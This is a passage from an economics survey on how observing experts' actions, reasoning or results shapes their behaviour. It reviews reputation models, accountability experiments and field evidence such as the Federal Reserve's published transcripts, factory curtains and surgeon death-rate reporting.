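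| The choice | Everyone, whether or not the reform is sound | 0.25 from officials who share her aims, 0 from the rest | −0.875 |
| The choice and the result | Everyone, but only if the reform is sound | 0.875 from officials who share her aims, 0.625 from the rest | 0.25 |
| The choice, the effort and the result (better equilibrium) | Only officials who share her aims, and only if the reform is sound | 1 | 0.25 |
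| The choice, the effort and the result (worse equilibria) | Everyone, whether or not the reform is sound | The same from everyone, somewhere from 0.25 to 1 | −0.75 to 0 |

If the principal sees results but not effort, she keeps the officials whose reforms succeed, because those who share her aims work harder and succeed more often. This gives every official a reason to launch only sound reforms and to work on them, but it also leads her to replace officials who rightly declined an unsound reform.

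Once the principal sees an official's effort, she learns nothing more about his aims from the result. She would keep a diligent official even if his reform failed, so he works to look committed. In the better equilibrium, this makes him work harder than the hope of success would, and she also learns more about which officials share her aims. In the worse equilibria, officials work just as visibly on reforms they know will fail. Liu proves that letting the principal see only the official's choice is always the worst arrangement, which agrees with Prat's Proposition 4. Whether she should also see effort depends on which equilibrium arises and how much she values learning about her officials.

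Liu applies the model to "face innovation" in China, where local officials launch reforms mainly to appear progressive. They usually change posts within three years, before anyone can judge the results. Jessica Teets has proposed that superiors assess both an official's efforts to make a reform last and the reform's long-term performance. Liu doubts that superiors could keep to this rule, because they would be reluctant to punish an official who had visibly done everything right.

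### When pay depends on a supervisor's opinion

An agent can conform without caring about his reputation. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) considers a firm that wants its workers to exert effort and pays them according to a supervisor's subjective assessment. A worker who can guess what the supervisor thinks then has a reason to agree with her.

To see how strong the effect can be, suppose a worker has to estimate the cost of a project and is paid more the closer his report is to his supervisor's own estimate. He thinks the cost will be 90, but guesses from a remark she made that she thinks it will be 60. Assume that the errors in his estimate, her estimate and his impression of hers are independent and have equal variance, and that neither of them has any other information. His estimate differs from hers because of two errors, his and hers, but his impression differs from hers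 because of only one. To get as close to her estimate as he can, he therefore gives his impression twice the weight of his own estimate and reports 70, instead of the 90 he would report if he had no idea what she thought.

The supervisor knows her own estimate, so she can correct for the agent's leaning toward it. But she doesn't know how far he misread that estimate, and his error is mixed into his report. The best she can recover is his own estimate with five times its original error variance.

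In Holmstrom's analysis of moral hazard, any signal that carries information about effort improves the contract. In Prendergast's model, the supervisor's estimate is such a signal, since a worker who has studied the project tends to come closer to it. But unlike Holmstrom's repairman, this worker also makes a report, and he can shift it toward the estimate the firm uses to check it. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Concealing the worker's action is no remedy, because the firm has to see his report. In the numerical case, concealing the supervisor's opinion from the worker until he has reported would help.

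An adviser can slant his advice toward what the principal will like even without such pay. In Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), *Pandering to Persuade*, the adviser agrees with the principal about the projects but ignores the value she could get by choosing none of them. If that value is moderate, he favours projects that will look better to her, sometimes even when another project would be better for both of them. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) assumes only that an informed person dislikes appearing to disagree with his listener. He discloses part of what he knows, and what he discloses tends to confirm the prior view of whichever of them is more confident. This looks like flattery when the listener is more confident, but when the speaker is more confident he tends to confirm his own opinion.

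### Committees

When several agents decide together, secrecy can cause the conformism that it prevents in Prat's model. *Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) studies members who each want to appear competent. If they vote in secret, outsiders judge each of them by the group's decision, and the members tend to vote for the option that the voting rule favours.

Suppose a committee of five votes in secret and needs four votes to adopt a reform. If it adopts a bad reform, outsiders know that at least four members were wrong. If it rejects a good one, they know only that at least two were. This suggests why a member who doubts his judgement might prefer to vote no. Levy finds that secret voting makes such a committee more conservative than the voting rule alone would. When outsiders can see each vote, this effect disappears and the committee is more likely to adopt reforms. She also finds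 that secret voting can produce better decisions than open voting if the committee has the right rule, so the case for open voting depends on the rule.

The balance changes again if members talk before they vote. In the model of *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, members pool their information when they deliberate in secret, and they vote for whatever the combined information supports. When outsiders see both the discussion and the votes, each member votes according to his own signal. Less able members do this even when the discussion has convinced them that their signal is wrong, because outsiders would notice if they changed position.

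### When the agent can avoid a result

In Prat's model, the manager learns whether he was right whichever portfolio he buys. An adviser who never proposes a project usually produces no result that could show whether he was right, so he can protect his reputation by proposing nothing instead of imitating able people.

*Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) shows when an expert would choose simple advice over more accurate advice. An expert can recommend an action outright or only under a stated condition. The condition makes the advice more accurate if he is competent and is useless if he isn't, so the result is evidence of whether he is competent. In one of the paper's cases, the initial belief that he is competent is 1/4. Conditional advice is right 60% of the time and simple advice 50%. If conditional advice proves right, the belief rises to 3/8, and if it proves wrong, it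 falls to 1/16. The average is still 1/4, so an expert whose reward is proportional to the belief expects no loss from conditional advice and gives it because it is more accurate. But if each gain in reputation is worth less to him than the last, he may give simple advice to avoid the risk. With a reward proportional to the square root of the belief, he does so if he values a perfect reputation more than about three times as much as being right.

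Advisers may be too cautious even when their reward is proportional to the belief that they are able. In Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2026), *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, an adviser decides whether to recommend a risky project. His reputation changes with the project's success or failure if he recommends it, and stays the same if he doesn't. Suppose the organisation gains as much from success as it loses from failure, so it wants him to recommend every project with at least an even chance of success. With one choice of numbers in the paper's formulas, eight out of sixteen advisers would recommend their projects, and five of those projects would succeed. Success raises the belief that an adviser is able from 0.50 to 0.56, and failure lowers it to 0.40, so the average change across the eight is zero. But an adviser whose project has exactly an even chance can expect a belief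 of only 0.48 if he recommends it, compared with 0.50 if he doesn't.

Lukyanov and colleagues prove that paying advisers after failure is a cheaper remedy than the obvious one, a bonus for success. An adviser whose project has an even chance of success values the two payments equally if they are the same size. But the organisation would pay the bonus to five advisers, most of whom would have recommended their projects anyway, and the failure payment to only three. A promise not to dismiss the adviser could replace the cash. The result requires an organisation that can commit to such a promise, which Prat's principal cannot do. It also matters that advisers don't know their own ability. Lukyanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which advisers who do know it recommend too many risky projects.

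Hiding a consequence can help here too. Suppose an internal review vetoes some bad projects. A veto that outsiders can see damages the adviser's reputation as much as a failed launch would, so he needs less compensation for speaking up if they cannot tell a vetoed project from one that nobody proposed. Hiding vetoes helps only while advisers are too cautious, and cancelling projects can have its own drawback. In *When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011), a principal who cancels a reform after bad early news never learns whether it would have worked, and the possibility of cancellation leads less well informed experts to recommend reform more often.

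A good reputation may make an expert more cautious. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, derive the lowest chance of success at which an expert will recommend a risky option:

F / (S + b + F),

where S is the value to him of the reputation he gains by succeeding, F is the value of what he loses by failing, and b is any bonus for success. If S and b are 0.1 and F is 0.2 for a junior expert, he needs a 50% chance. A senior expert has less left to gain and further to fall. If his S is 0.04 and his F is 0.3, he needs 68%. Lukyanov and Vlasova partly attribute this caution to the fact that clients follow senior experts more often, which exposes more of their failures. But that probability cancels out of the formula, so the result rests on their assumption that failure hurts more, relative to the benefit of success, as reputation rises. They also give examples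 in which the pattern reverses.

How much a failure reveals about ability can also depend on other people's effort. In Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026), *Endogenous Vindication*, an expert certifies a project and a client carries it out. Suppose able experts are right 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and the expert is equally likely to be either. A success raises the belief that he is able from 0.50 to 0.60, however hard the client worked. A failure lowers it to 0.46 if the client's effort gave a sound project a 40% chance of success, but to 0.29 if it gave a 90% chance, because poor execution is then a less likely explanation. Anything that makes effort easier for clients can therefore lead an expert who dislikes risk to his income to stop certifying projects. The proof covers a range of cases but does not show that this is the usual outcome, and the effect disappears if the expert's reward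 is proportional to the belief.

*Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) describes an adviser who influences how others will test him. He warns that a project will be difficult. If the workers use their standard method, the outcome shows whether he was right, but a more expensive method succeeds either way. Each worker can learn the standard method cheaply by watching the previous one use it. After a result that improves his reputation, the adviser withholds the next project, so the next worker has no one to watch and finds the expensive method more attractive. The adviser can then resume his warnings with less risk. Everyone can still see every result, but the most informative kind has temporarily stopped. A numerical example shows that this can happen, but not how often it would.

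The table compares the main models. "Not compared" means that the model's results do not turn on whether the principal can see that item.

| Assumption | Effect of seeing actions | Effect of seeing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Prat's original assumptions | Harmful if one signal realisation is much more flattering than the other, otherwise useful | Never harmful |
| One mistake costs more than the other (Fox and Van Weelden) | If the principal is nearly sure of the state beforehand, harmful when she also sees consequences | Can make decisions more accurate but more costly |
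| The agent must work to become informed (Bar-Isaac) | More or less research, depending on which projects visibility favours | Not compared |
| The agent must carry out his decision (*Motivating Careerists*) | Seeing effort may worsen the choice of reform but increase the work on it | Better than seeing the choice alone |
| Pay depends on a supervisor's opinion (Prendergast) | The agent biases his report toward her view | Not compared |
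| Several agents vote (Levy) | Removes the pull toward the voting rule's bias, though secrecy with the right rule can do better | Not compared |
| The agent can avoid a result (Lukyanov and colleagues) | Not compared | Visible failures make advisers too cautious, and confidential vetoes reduce the problem |

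## Experiments with people judged on process or on results

In a real committee or fund, an outsider rarely knows what information an expert had, so it is hard to tell whether the expert ignored it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving participants private signals and recording how each person uses them. Economists have done this with committees whose members want to appear competent. Psychologists have run many more experiments on *accountability*, in which people expect to justify how they reached a judgement or to answer for its accuracy. The two groups seem at first to disagree about whether it helps to examine how people decide.

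### Committees that want to look well informed

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* presents a model of committees and an experiment that Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes ran with 132 students in Zurich in 2013. The students played twenty rounds in groups of three, each with two committee members and an observer. In every round a coin toss selected a blue or a red jar, and the committee had to decide which colour it was. Each member had a one in four chance of being well informed, in which case she received a ball that always matched the jar. Otherwise she received a ball drawn at random from the jar, where 11 of the 20 balls had the jar's colour, so it matched only 55% of the time. Each member knew whether she was well informed.

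The members told each other the colour of their balls, or declined to, then chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose red only if both members voted for it. Finally, the observer stated how likely she thought it that a member was well informed. The members' pay depended entirely on this number, and the observer's pay depended mostly on its accuracy. She always learned the jar's true colour and the committee's decision, but Fehrler and Hughes varied what else she saw:

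| What else the observer saw | Well-informed members who lied about their ball | Poorly informed members who lied about their ball | Wrong decisions, blue jar | Wrong decisions, red jar | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1% | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Each member's vote | 19% | 4% | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| Votes, messages and chat | 1% | 8% | 16% | 51% | 33% |

Committees that the observer could watch were much worse at identifying red jars and better at identifying blue ones, because the decision defaulted to blue when members disagreed and stuck to their own colours. Overall, committees decided correctly 73% of the time in private and 67% of the time when the observer saw everything. Judging by the paper's standard errors, chance could easily explain that difference, but the evidence for the effect on each colour is much stronger.

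The harm is clearest when the jar was red and one member knew it, but her poorly informed partner had drawn a blue ball. Such committees never chose the wrong color in private, but they chose blue 45% of the time when the observer saw everything.

When a partner who claimed to be well informed had reported the other colour, 47% of poorly informed members changed their vote. Fehrler and Hughes had predicted that none would, since changing would reveal that they were poorly informed. In private, all of them changed. Changing cost them only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average, and some may have been willing to pay that to get the answer right. They might be less willing if their jobs were at stake, so an experiment with such small sums could understate the effect.

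Members were also less frank about how well informed they were when the observer could read the chat. In private, 92% said how well informed they were, and almost nobody lied. When the observer could read the chat, only half said anything about it. Four in five of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were false. The claims still carried some information, because three-quarters would have been false if members had made them regardless of the truth.

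The model's main prediction was that showing the observer votes but not discussions would do no harm, because members would still be honest with each other in private. Instead, nearly a fifth of the well-informed members misled their partners. The observer judged each member by her own vote, so a well-informed member lost nothing when her partner voted wrongly, and a partner who copied her would have looked as able as she did.

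Observers were better at telling well-informed members from the others when they saw everything. On average, they gave well-informed members a 61% chance of being well informed and the others 29%, compared with 54% and 37% when they saw only the committee's decision. Full transparency still worsened decisions about red jars, whereas in Prat's original example it worsens both decisions and the observer's ability to tell members apart. Unlike in that example, the pressure to conform did not come from an expectation that able members would favour one option, since the colours were equally likely. Members instead conformed to the habit of never changing their minds, which marked out able people.

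Publishing votes can also restrain members who have a stake in the decision. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2016), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, studied committees whose members are biased toward one option, want to look competent and may abstain. Outsiders see each vote under public voting and only the totals under secret voting. Public voting reduces the bias of competent members, and secret voting reduces that of incompetent ones. A plausible reason is that a competent member doesn't want outsiders to see her vote against good evidence, while an incompetent member may follow his bias and vote because abstaining in public would reveal that he has no evidence. As in Levy's model, the better rule depends on the committee. Mattozzi and Nakaguma conclude that public voting produces better decisions when biases are large and secret voting when they are small, and they report experimental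 evidence consistent with this.

### Explaining a judgement or answering for the result

Subjects in accountability experiments usually have no career to protect. Under *process accountability*, they expect to explain how they reached a judgement, while under *outcome accountability* they expect the experimenters to assess only whether they were right. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews this work and finds that most of it favours process accountability. For instance, people who had to justify their procedure searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to continue a failing project just because they had already invested in it.

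In a 1996 experiment included in the review, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge the attitudes of others. Some subjects expected an interview about how they made their judgements, while others could earn money for accuracy. Those who expected the interview gave better calibrated probabilities, meaning that when they said 70%, for example, they were right closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which gives him a reason to succeed but doesn't help him do it.

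The advantage of process accountability depends on the kind of judgement. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people learned to predict a quantity from several cues. Process accountability improved judgement when each cue counted separately, as when a larger floor area adds to the price of a house whatever its age. The improvement disappeared when the effect of one cue depended on the others. Having to explain a judgement encourages people to analyse what each cue contributes, which is less useful in complex cases, where they may do better by comparing a new case with ones they remember. Patil and colleagues write in their review that outcome accountability led to better performance on the complex tasks, but De Langhe and colleagues claim only that process accountability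 lost its advantage. A later study, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, suggests that even the benefit in simple tasks may be unreliable.

A much larger experiment favoured outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied 1,850 people who spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a given date. All received the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally. About two-thirds worked in teams.

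Half of the process score measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, including how often participants updated their forecasts and how many sources they linked to. Participants knew the general approach but not the formula. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful each participant's written reasoning was and how well it applied the training.

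Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. They first averaged the forecasts within each condition and scored the averages:

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the averaged forecasts | How often readers changed their own forecast after reading an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
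| Accuracy and process | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The difference between forecasters judged on accuracy and those judged on process was 0.23 standard deviations. For a question with two possible answers, that is like giving the right answer a 63% chance rather than 59%. The difference was smaller among individual forecasters. Those judged on process had Brier scores 0.018 worse on average, and they were no worse by another measure of error. They did as well as the others on early questions but fell behind on later ones.

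A separate group that was not held accountable scored 0.41, but its members received no training or feedback, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they were not well matched with the other groups. The ranking of the three main conditions is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them.

In every condition, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate. Forecasters scored on process followed the practices more diligently but forecast less accurately. Perhaps those scored on accuracy used a practice mainly when it helped, while those scored on process had a reason to use it even when it didn't. All the forecasters could see how their questions turned out, but only those scored on accuracy were rewarded for learning from the results.

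Process accountability helped people share what they knew. Forecasters in that condition wrote the most persuasive explanations, and across all conditions, 85% of the changes readers made in response to explanations made their forecasts more accurate. These changes improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever condition the explanation came from, so the gain came from persuading more readers. Forecasters held accountable for both accuracy and process kept most of this gain, and their own forecasts were about as accurate as those of forecasters held accountable for accuracy alone.

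Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, studied the mistakes that each kind of accountability encourages. Their subjects learned to predict an outcome from several cues that were only loosely related to it. Process accountability led them to stick to the rules too closely, and outcome accountability led them to stray too far. In two further studies, self-focused group norms reduced the excessive conformity under process accountability, while norms focused on other people reduced the excessive deviation under outcome accountability. Patil (2014) concludes in her dissertation, *Systemic incongruity*, that an organisation can limit both errors by pairing process accountability with an individualist culture, or outcome accountability with a collectivist one.

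### Why the findings seem to clash

One possible explanation is that people conform only if they know what the evaluator wants. Patil and colleagues point out that subjects in most process experiments did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good. Their safest course was to weigh the evidence from several sides and reach a judgement they could defend to anyone. Most organisations, however, have accepted procedures, and employees can defend themselves by following these even when they are inadequate. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with Tetlock, writes that accountability sometimes leads people to "conform with the views of the audience".

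The other results fit this explanation fairly well. The forecasters had guidelines and examples of highly rated explanations, and Patil, Tetlock and Mellers's subjects had rules they could follow too closely. The committee members in Zurich had no official standard, but they could work out that an able member would never change her vote. However, none of these experiments changed only the subjects' knowledge of the standard. In the laboratory studies, subjects under process accountability also often expected an interview, whereas those under outcome accountability often just received a bonus. Patil and colleagues suggest that an interview may have made people feel that their views mattered, which could account for some of the benefit.

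Private information is another possible explanation. In a typical laboratory task, the experimenters supply all the cues and know the right answer, so subjects have no private signals to suppress when they must explain themselves. The Zurich observers, by contrast, could not check which members were well informed, and members exploited this.

The forecasters scored on process may have been less accurate because they put their effort into producing good explanations instead of learning from their mistakes. Conformism of the kind Prat describes is probably not the cause. The forecasters did know things that their raters did not, but the raters read each explanation with the forecaster's probability removed, so the forecasters had little reason to shade their probabilities to please them. If misdirected effort was the cause, scoring people on their reasoning can make their judgements worse even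 when they don't hide what they know.

The effect of accountability also depends on the task. Process accountability seems to work best when a known method reliably leads to the right answer, as in De Langhe and colleagues' simpler tasks. In a changing environment, a method can become outdated, and people judged on results have more reason to notice. Chang and colleagues cite a 1999 flight-simulator experiment in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed. However, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

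But the nature of the task cannot explain the Zurich results. The committees had an easy problem, since a poorly informed member only needed to follow a well-informed one. They solved it perfectly in private but often failed at the same task when the observer saw everything.

The experiments also differ in whether the evaluator committed to a scoring rule in advance, which may matter more than any of these differences. Chang and colleagues fixed their formula beforehand, as Holmstrom's principal does, and guaranteed accuracy a share of the score in the mixed condition. The Zurich observers formed an opinion of each member from whatever they saw, like the principal in Prat's model. When Chang and colleagues scored process as well as accuracy, individual forecasts were no less accurate, and only the averaged forecasts were slightly worse. This suggests that examining someone's reasoning is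 less harmful if the evaluator has committed to rewarding good results, but it doesn't establish it, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

The Zurich experiment did not test the situation in which Prat expects the most conformism, either. The observers learned the jar's colour in every round, so members always risked being caught in a mistake. Fehrler and Hughes could have withheld the colour in some rounds to see whether more members stuck to the wrong answer. The tournament forecasters also learned within months whether they were right, and those held accountable for accuracy received new scores about three times a month.

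Career concerns in the laboratory also last only a short time. The Zurich students earned about 47 francs each on top of a fee for attending, and they changed partners every round. A bad rating cost a member money in that round but did not carry over to the next, and nobody could build a reputation that would let her risk an unpopular opinion. Using professionals as subjects, as *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* did with regulators, makes the sample more realistic but does not put the subjects' careers at risk.

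## Evidence from central banks, factories, funds and hospitals

Unlike the students in Zurich, who had only a few francs at stake, the people who set American interest rates have careers to protect. In October 1993 they learned that the public would be able to read what they had said to one another in private meetings. Transcripts survive from before and after that month, so economists have been able to study how experts behave when outsiders begin to observe their reasoning.

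### The Federal Reserve's hidden transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, meets eight times a year, mainly to set a target for a short-term interest rate. Its nineteen members are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one time. Under Alan Greenspan, chairman from 1987 to 2006, members first gave descriptions of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. Greenspan then proposed a policy, the others responded, and the committee voted.

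Fed staff had recorded FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed the recordings were erased once the minutes were published, but the staff had also typed transcripts and kept them. As Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) recount in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, most members discovered this during a conference call on 15 October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. Members then expected it to publish new transcripts in the same way, and it formally decided to do so in 1995. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

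The Fed published its members' votes both before and after 1993, so the change affected only whether the public could see their reasoning. After the five-year delay, readers would also know how the economy had turned out, which in Prat's model makes it safer to reveal an action. The delay may protect honesty less well at the Fed than in the model, since it is hard to trace the inflation rate three years later to one member's advice.

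### Fewer objections to the chairman

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) asked whether members became less willing to disagree with Greenspan aloud. Votes would have been a poor measure, because members often objected to a proposal and then voted for it. Meade (2005) compares this with the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the rate of dissent was 40% in the justices' private conferences but 9% in their official decisions.

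Meade and Stasavage therefore used the transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 to record what each member said about Greenspan's proposal. Meade's version of this record contains 1,205 stated preferences, each scored 0 if the member agreed with the proposal, −1 if the member wanted a lower interest rate and 1 if the member wanted a higher one.

After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement, even when Meade and Stasavage controlled for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. An earlier version of the study, Meade and Stasavage (2004), found the same for opinions about which way the committee should lean in future. Votes did not change, which is consistent with publication being the cause, since votes had always been public.

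Members also became less likely to object to a proposal and then vote for it. In a published transcript, doing so would look like giving way. Some of the missing objections may therefore have been ones that members were never going to press. People on the Zurich committees similarly stuck to their first opinion because changing it would have looked weak.

Meade and Stasavage measured disagreement, not the quality of decisions. They suggest that Greenspan's views may have come to dominate. They also mention, in a summary written during the late-2000s credit crisis, complaints that American interest rates had been too low for too long. But their data end in 1997, and nobody knows whether the missing objections would have improved policy. Members may also have agreed more for unrelated reasons. For example, there was a recession in the earlier part of the period, and the right policy may have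 been less controversial later.

### Better preparation or more conformity?

Hansen and colleagues, including Prat, tried to address this problem by looking at which members changed most. Besides measuring disagreement, they counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They then used a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as words about inflation or trade. With it they estimated how much of each member's remarks belonged to each of forty groups. They also used the topics that best predicted disagreement in Meade's record to estimate the probability that a member was not dissenting from Greenspan.

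After 1993, members spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They cited 45% more numbers in that discussion and 53% more in the discussion of the economy. Prepared speeches had largely replaced conversation. However, the estimated probability that a member agreed with Greenspan hardly changed, and the small change was toward disagreement. This fits poorly with Meade and Stasavage's result, although Hansen and colleagues used a different measure and followed only the nineteen members serving in October 1993.

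Hansen and colleagues put little weight on these averages. After 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interjections, and monetary economics was becoming more technical anyway. So they compared members with different amounts of experience at the Fed. Outsiders already know a lot about a veteran, so a newcomer has more reason to worry about his reputation. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, once said that a young president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". Stock analysts seem to behave similarly. Hansen and colleagues cite a study by Hong, Kubik and Solomon, which found that inexperienced analysts strayed less from the consensus forecast.

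The comparison uses this equation:

y = member effect + meeting effect + η · experience + φ · (experience × published) + error

Here y is any measure of how a member spoke at a meeting, and "published" is 1 after October 1993 and 0 before. The member effect allows for personal habits, and the meeting effect allows for anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession. The coefficient η allows for changes in members as they gain experience. The main coefficient, φ, measures how much publication changed the effect of an extra year at the Fed.

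The table shows how newcomers changed relative to colleagues with twenty more years of experience. Each figure is a percentage of the average before publication.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Share of remarks about data | +24% | No clear difference |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
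| Concentration on a few topics | No clear difference | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee's average choice of topics | −1% to −7%, depending on the measure | +5.5% on one measure, no clear difference on two |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not estimated | +3.5% |

In the discussion of the economy, newcomers brought more data and raised topics that their colleagues did not. Hansen and colleagues take this as evidence of discipline, since members who expect an audience have more reason to prepare. In the policy discussion, where Greenspan had just stated his position, newcomers spoke less often, asked fewer questions and agreed more, which looks like conformity. They gave their views in a few long statements, so they did not use fewer words overall.

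The evidence for conformity is clearer in the questions and statements than in the measure of dissent. The 3.5% effect is small and is no longer statistically significant when the topic model has seventy topics instead of forty. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's original record of who disagreed, newcomers again seemed to dissent less after publication, but the difference could have been due to chance.

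The evidence for better preparation also has a weakness. As a check, Hansen and colleagues pretended that the change had happened in October 1990 and repeated the analysis on meetings held before the real one. They should have found no effects, and only one of their measures of how members spoke showed a statistically significant effect. But the estimated increase in newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy was again about 48%. That estimate was imprecise enough to be noise, as they say, but the real estimate could also be partly noise. The share of remarks about data is better evidence, because it moved in the opposite direction in this check.

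### Did publication help on balance?

If newcomers prepared better but held back more, the committee could have had either more or less information. Hansen and colleagues tried to determine which by measuring influence. They treated a member as influential if his colleagues later discussed the topics he raised, especially if those colleagues were influential themselves. Google's original method of ranking web pages used the same idea.

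Newcomers' influence over what the committee discussed at its next meeting rose by 1% to 6% relative to veterans', depending on the measure of similarity. Their influence on Greenspan's remarks at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of preparation outweighed the harm from conformity, but add that this doesn't show that monetary policy improved.

Conformity could explain part of this result. The committee tends to return to the same subjects, so a newcomer who sticks to the standard agenda in one policy discussion will appear to have predicted the next one. Newcomers did move toward a narrower agenda in these discussions. A second measure is less open to this objection because it compares what a member said about the economy with what others said about policy later in the same meeting. By that measure, newcomers' influence on the committee rose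 by 2% to 7%, but the evidence that they influenced Greenspan was weak.

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate whether members gave the right advice. In their model, the economy needs either looser or tighter policy. Some members are experts who know which, while others are less well informed and want to pass for experts. Iaryczower and colleagues used members' recommendations between 1970 and 2008 to estimate how well informed each member was, which way they leaned and how much they cared about their reputation. They could then calculate how often members would have been right if their discussions had always been secret or always public.

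They found that publication made correct recommendations more likely in recessions, less likely in booms and more likely overall. This was mainly because members who usually favoured high or low interest rates suppressed that bias to look competent and impartial. The overall result depends on weighing mistakes in booms and recessions equally, so, as with the bridge inspectors, it could change if one kind of mistake did much more harm than the other.

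Both papers favour publication, but they support each other less than this suggests. Hansen and colleagues' case depends on better preparation, which Iaryczower and colleagues leave out of their model because members have large staffs to prepare for them. The papers also seem to disagree about who conformed. Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they left out all the governors except Greenspan, whereas Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that publication increased conformity among governors and reduced it among regional presidents. The two papers define conformity differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

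Another possibility is that members kept arguing, but outside the meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, wrote that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues reply that the results also hold for the presidents, who worked in cities around the country and had fewer chances to talk to him informally. That makes the explanation less likely, but members could still have argued in private telephone calls, which leave no transcript.

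The Bank of England's monetary policy committee held two-day meetings, with free debate on the first day and prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, after a delay of eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve, because members who know that outsiders will read their statements have a reason to argue carefully, while publishing the debate might stop them from trying out ideas. But a member could still use a prepared statement to defend a safe opinion.

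### Curtains in a factory

In Bernstein's (2012) field experiment at a Chinese factory, curtains around some production lines kept managers from seeing what workers did, but managers could still count what the lines produced. Output rose behind the curtains. Bernstein attributed the rise to better methods that workers did not use, or did not show, when managers were watching.

Suppose a worker finds that she can save time by fitting two parts in the opposite order from the official instructions. If a manager is watching, she may follow the instructions to avoid an argument, and the factory loses the benefit of what she knows. The loss is similar to the one in Prat's model, but there the fund manager ignores his information because acting on it would make him look less able. The worker isn't trying to look like an expert, and her method would probably impress anyone who took the time to understand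 it.

The remedy may differ as well. A factory could let workers try new methods without penalty and adopt those that succeed, so it might not need curtains. An investor can't solve her problem just by telling a fund manager to be bold, because she will still judge his ability by what he buys. Higher output also doesn't by itself prove that hidden methods were the reason. Curtains could reduce distractions or make a team feel closer, and people sometimes work harder because they know they are in an experiment.

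### Pension funds and mutual funds

The 1992 comparison by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, in which pension funds did worse than mutual funds, is closer to Prat's model because fund managers do want to look able. The pension fund managers' client is usually the treasury department of the company whose employees the fund covers, and it questions them closely. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny proposed this monitoring as one of several explanations for the poor returns.

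The comparison is only suggestive, because clients were not randomly assigned to managers. Treasury staff are also agents, with superiors to satisfy. They might choose managers who tell a convincing story, because that choice is easy to defend if returns are poor. The pension funds would then do worse because their clients chose badly, even if every manager followed his own judgement. Clients also saw both the managers' actions and their reasoning, so the comparison cannot show whether observing the actions or the reasoning did the harm.

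The mutual funds' actions were also partly visible. When Prat was writing, American funds had to disclose their holdings every six months, but managers could rearrange their portfolios just before disclosure and change them back afterwards. A better test would be to check whether managers who run both kinds of fund make more conventional purchases for the clients who question them.

### Surgeons judged by their death rates

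Hiding people's actions and judging them by results can also cause problems. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that publishing heart surgeons' death rates led surgeons to select healthier patients. The public could see the death rates but not the surgeons' decisions about whom to treat.

An invented example shows why a surgeon might do this. Suppose he operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. He can expect 2.8 deaths, a rate of 2.8%. If he turns away ten of the high-risk patients, he can expect 1.8 deaths among the remaining 90, and his published rate falls to 2% although he operates no better. If the ten he refused have a 20% chance of dying without surgery, expected deaths among the original 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 3.8.

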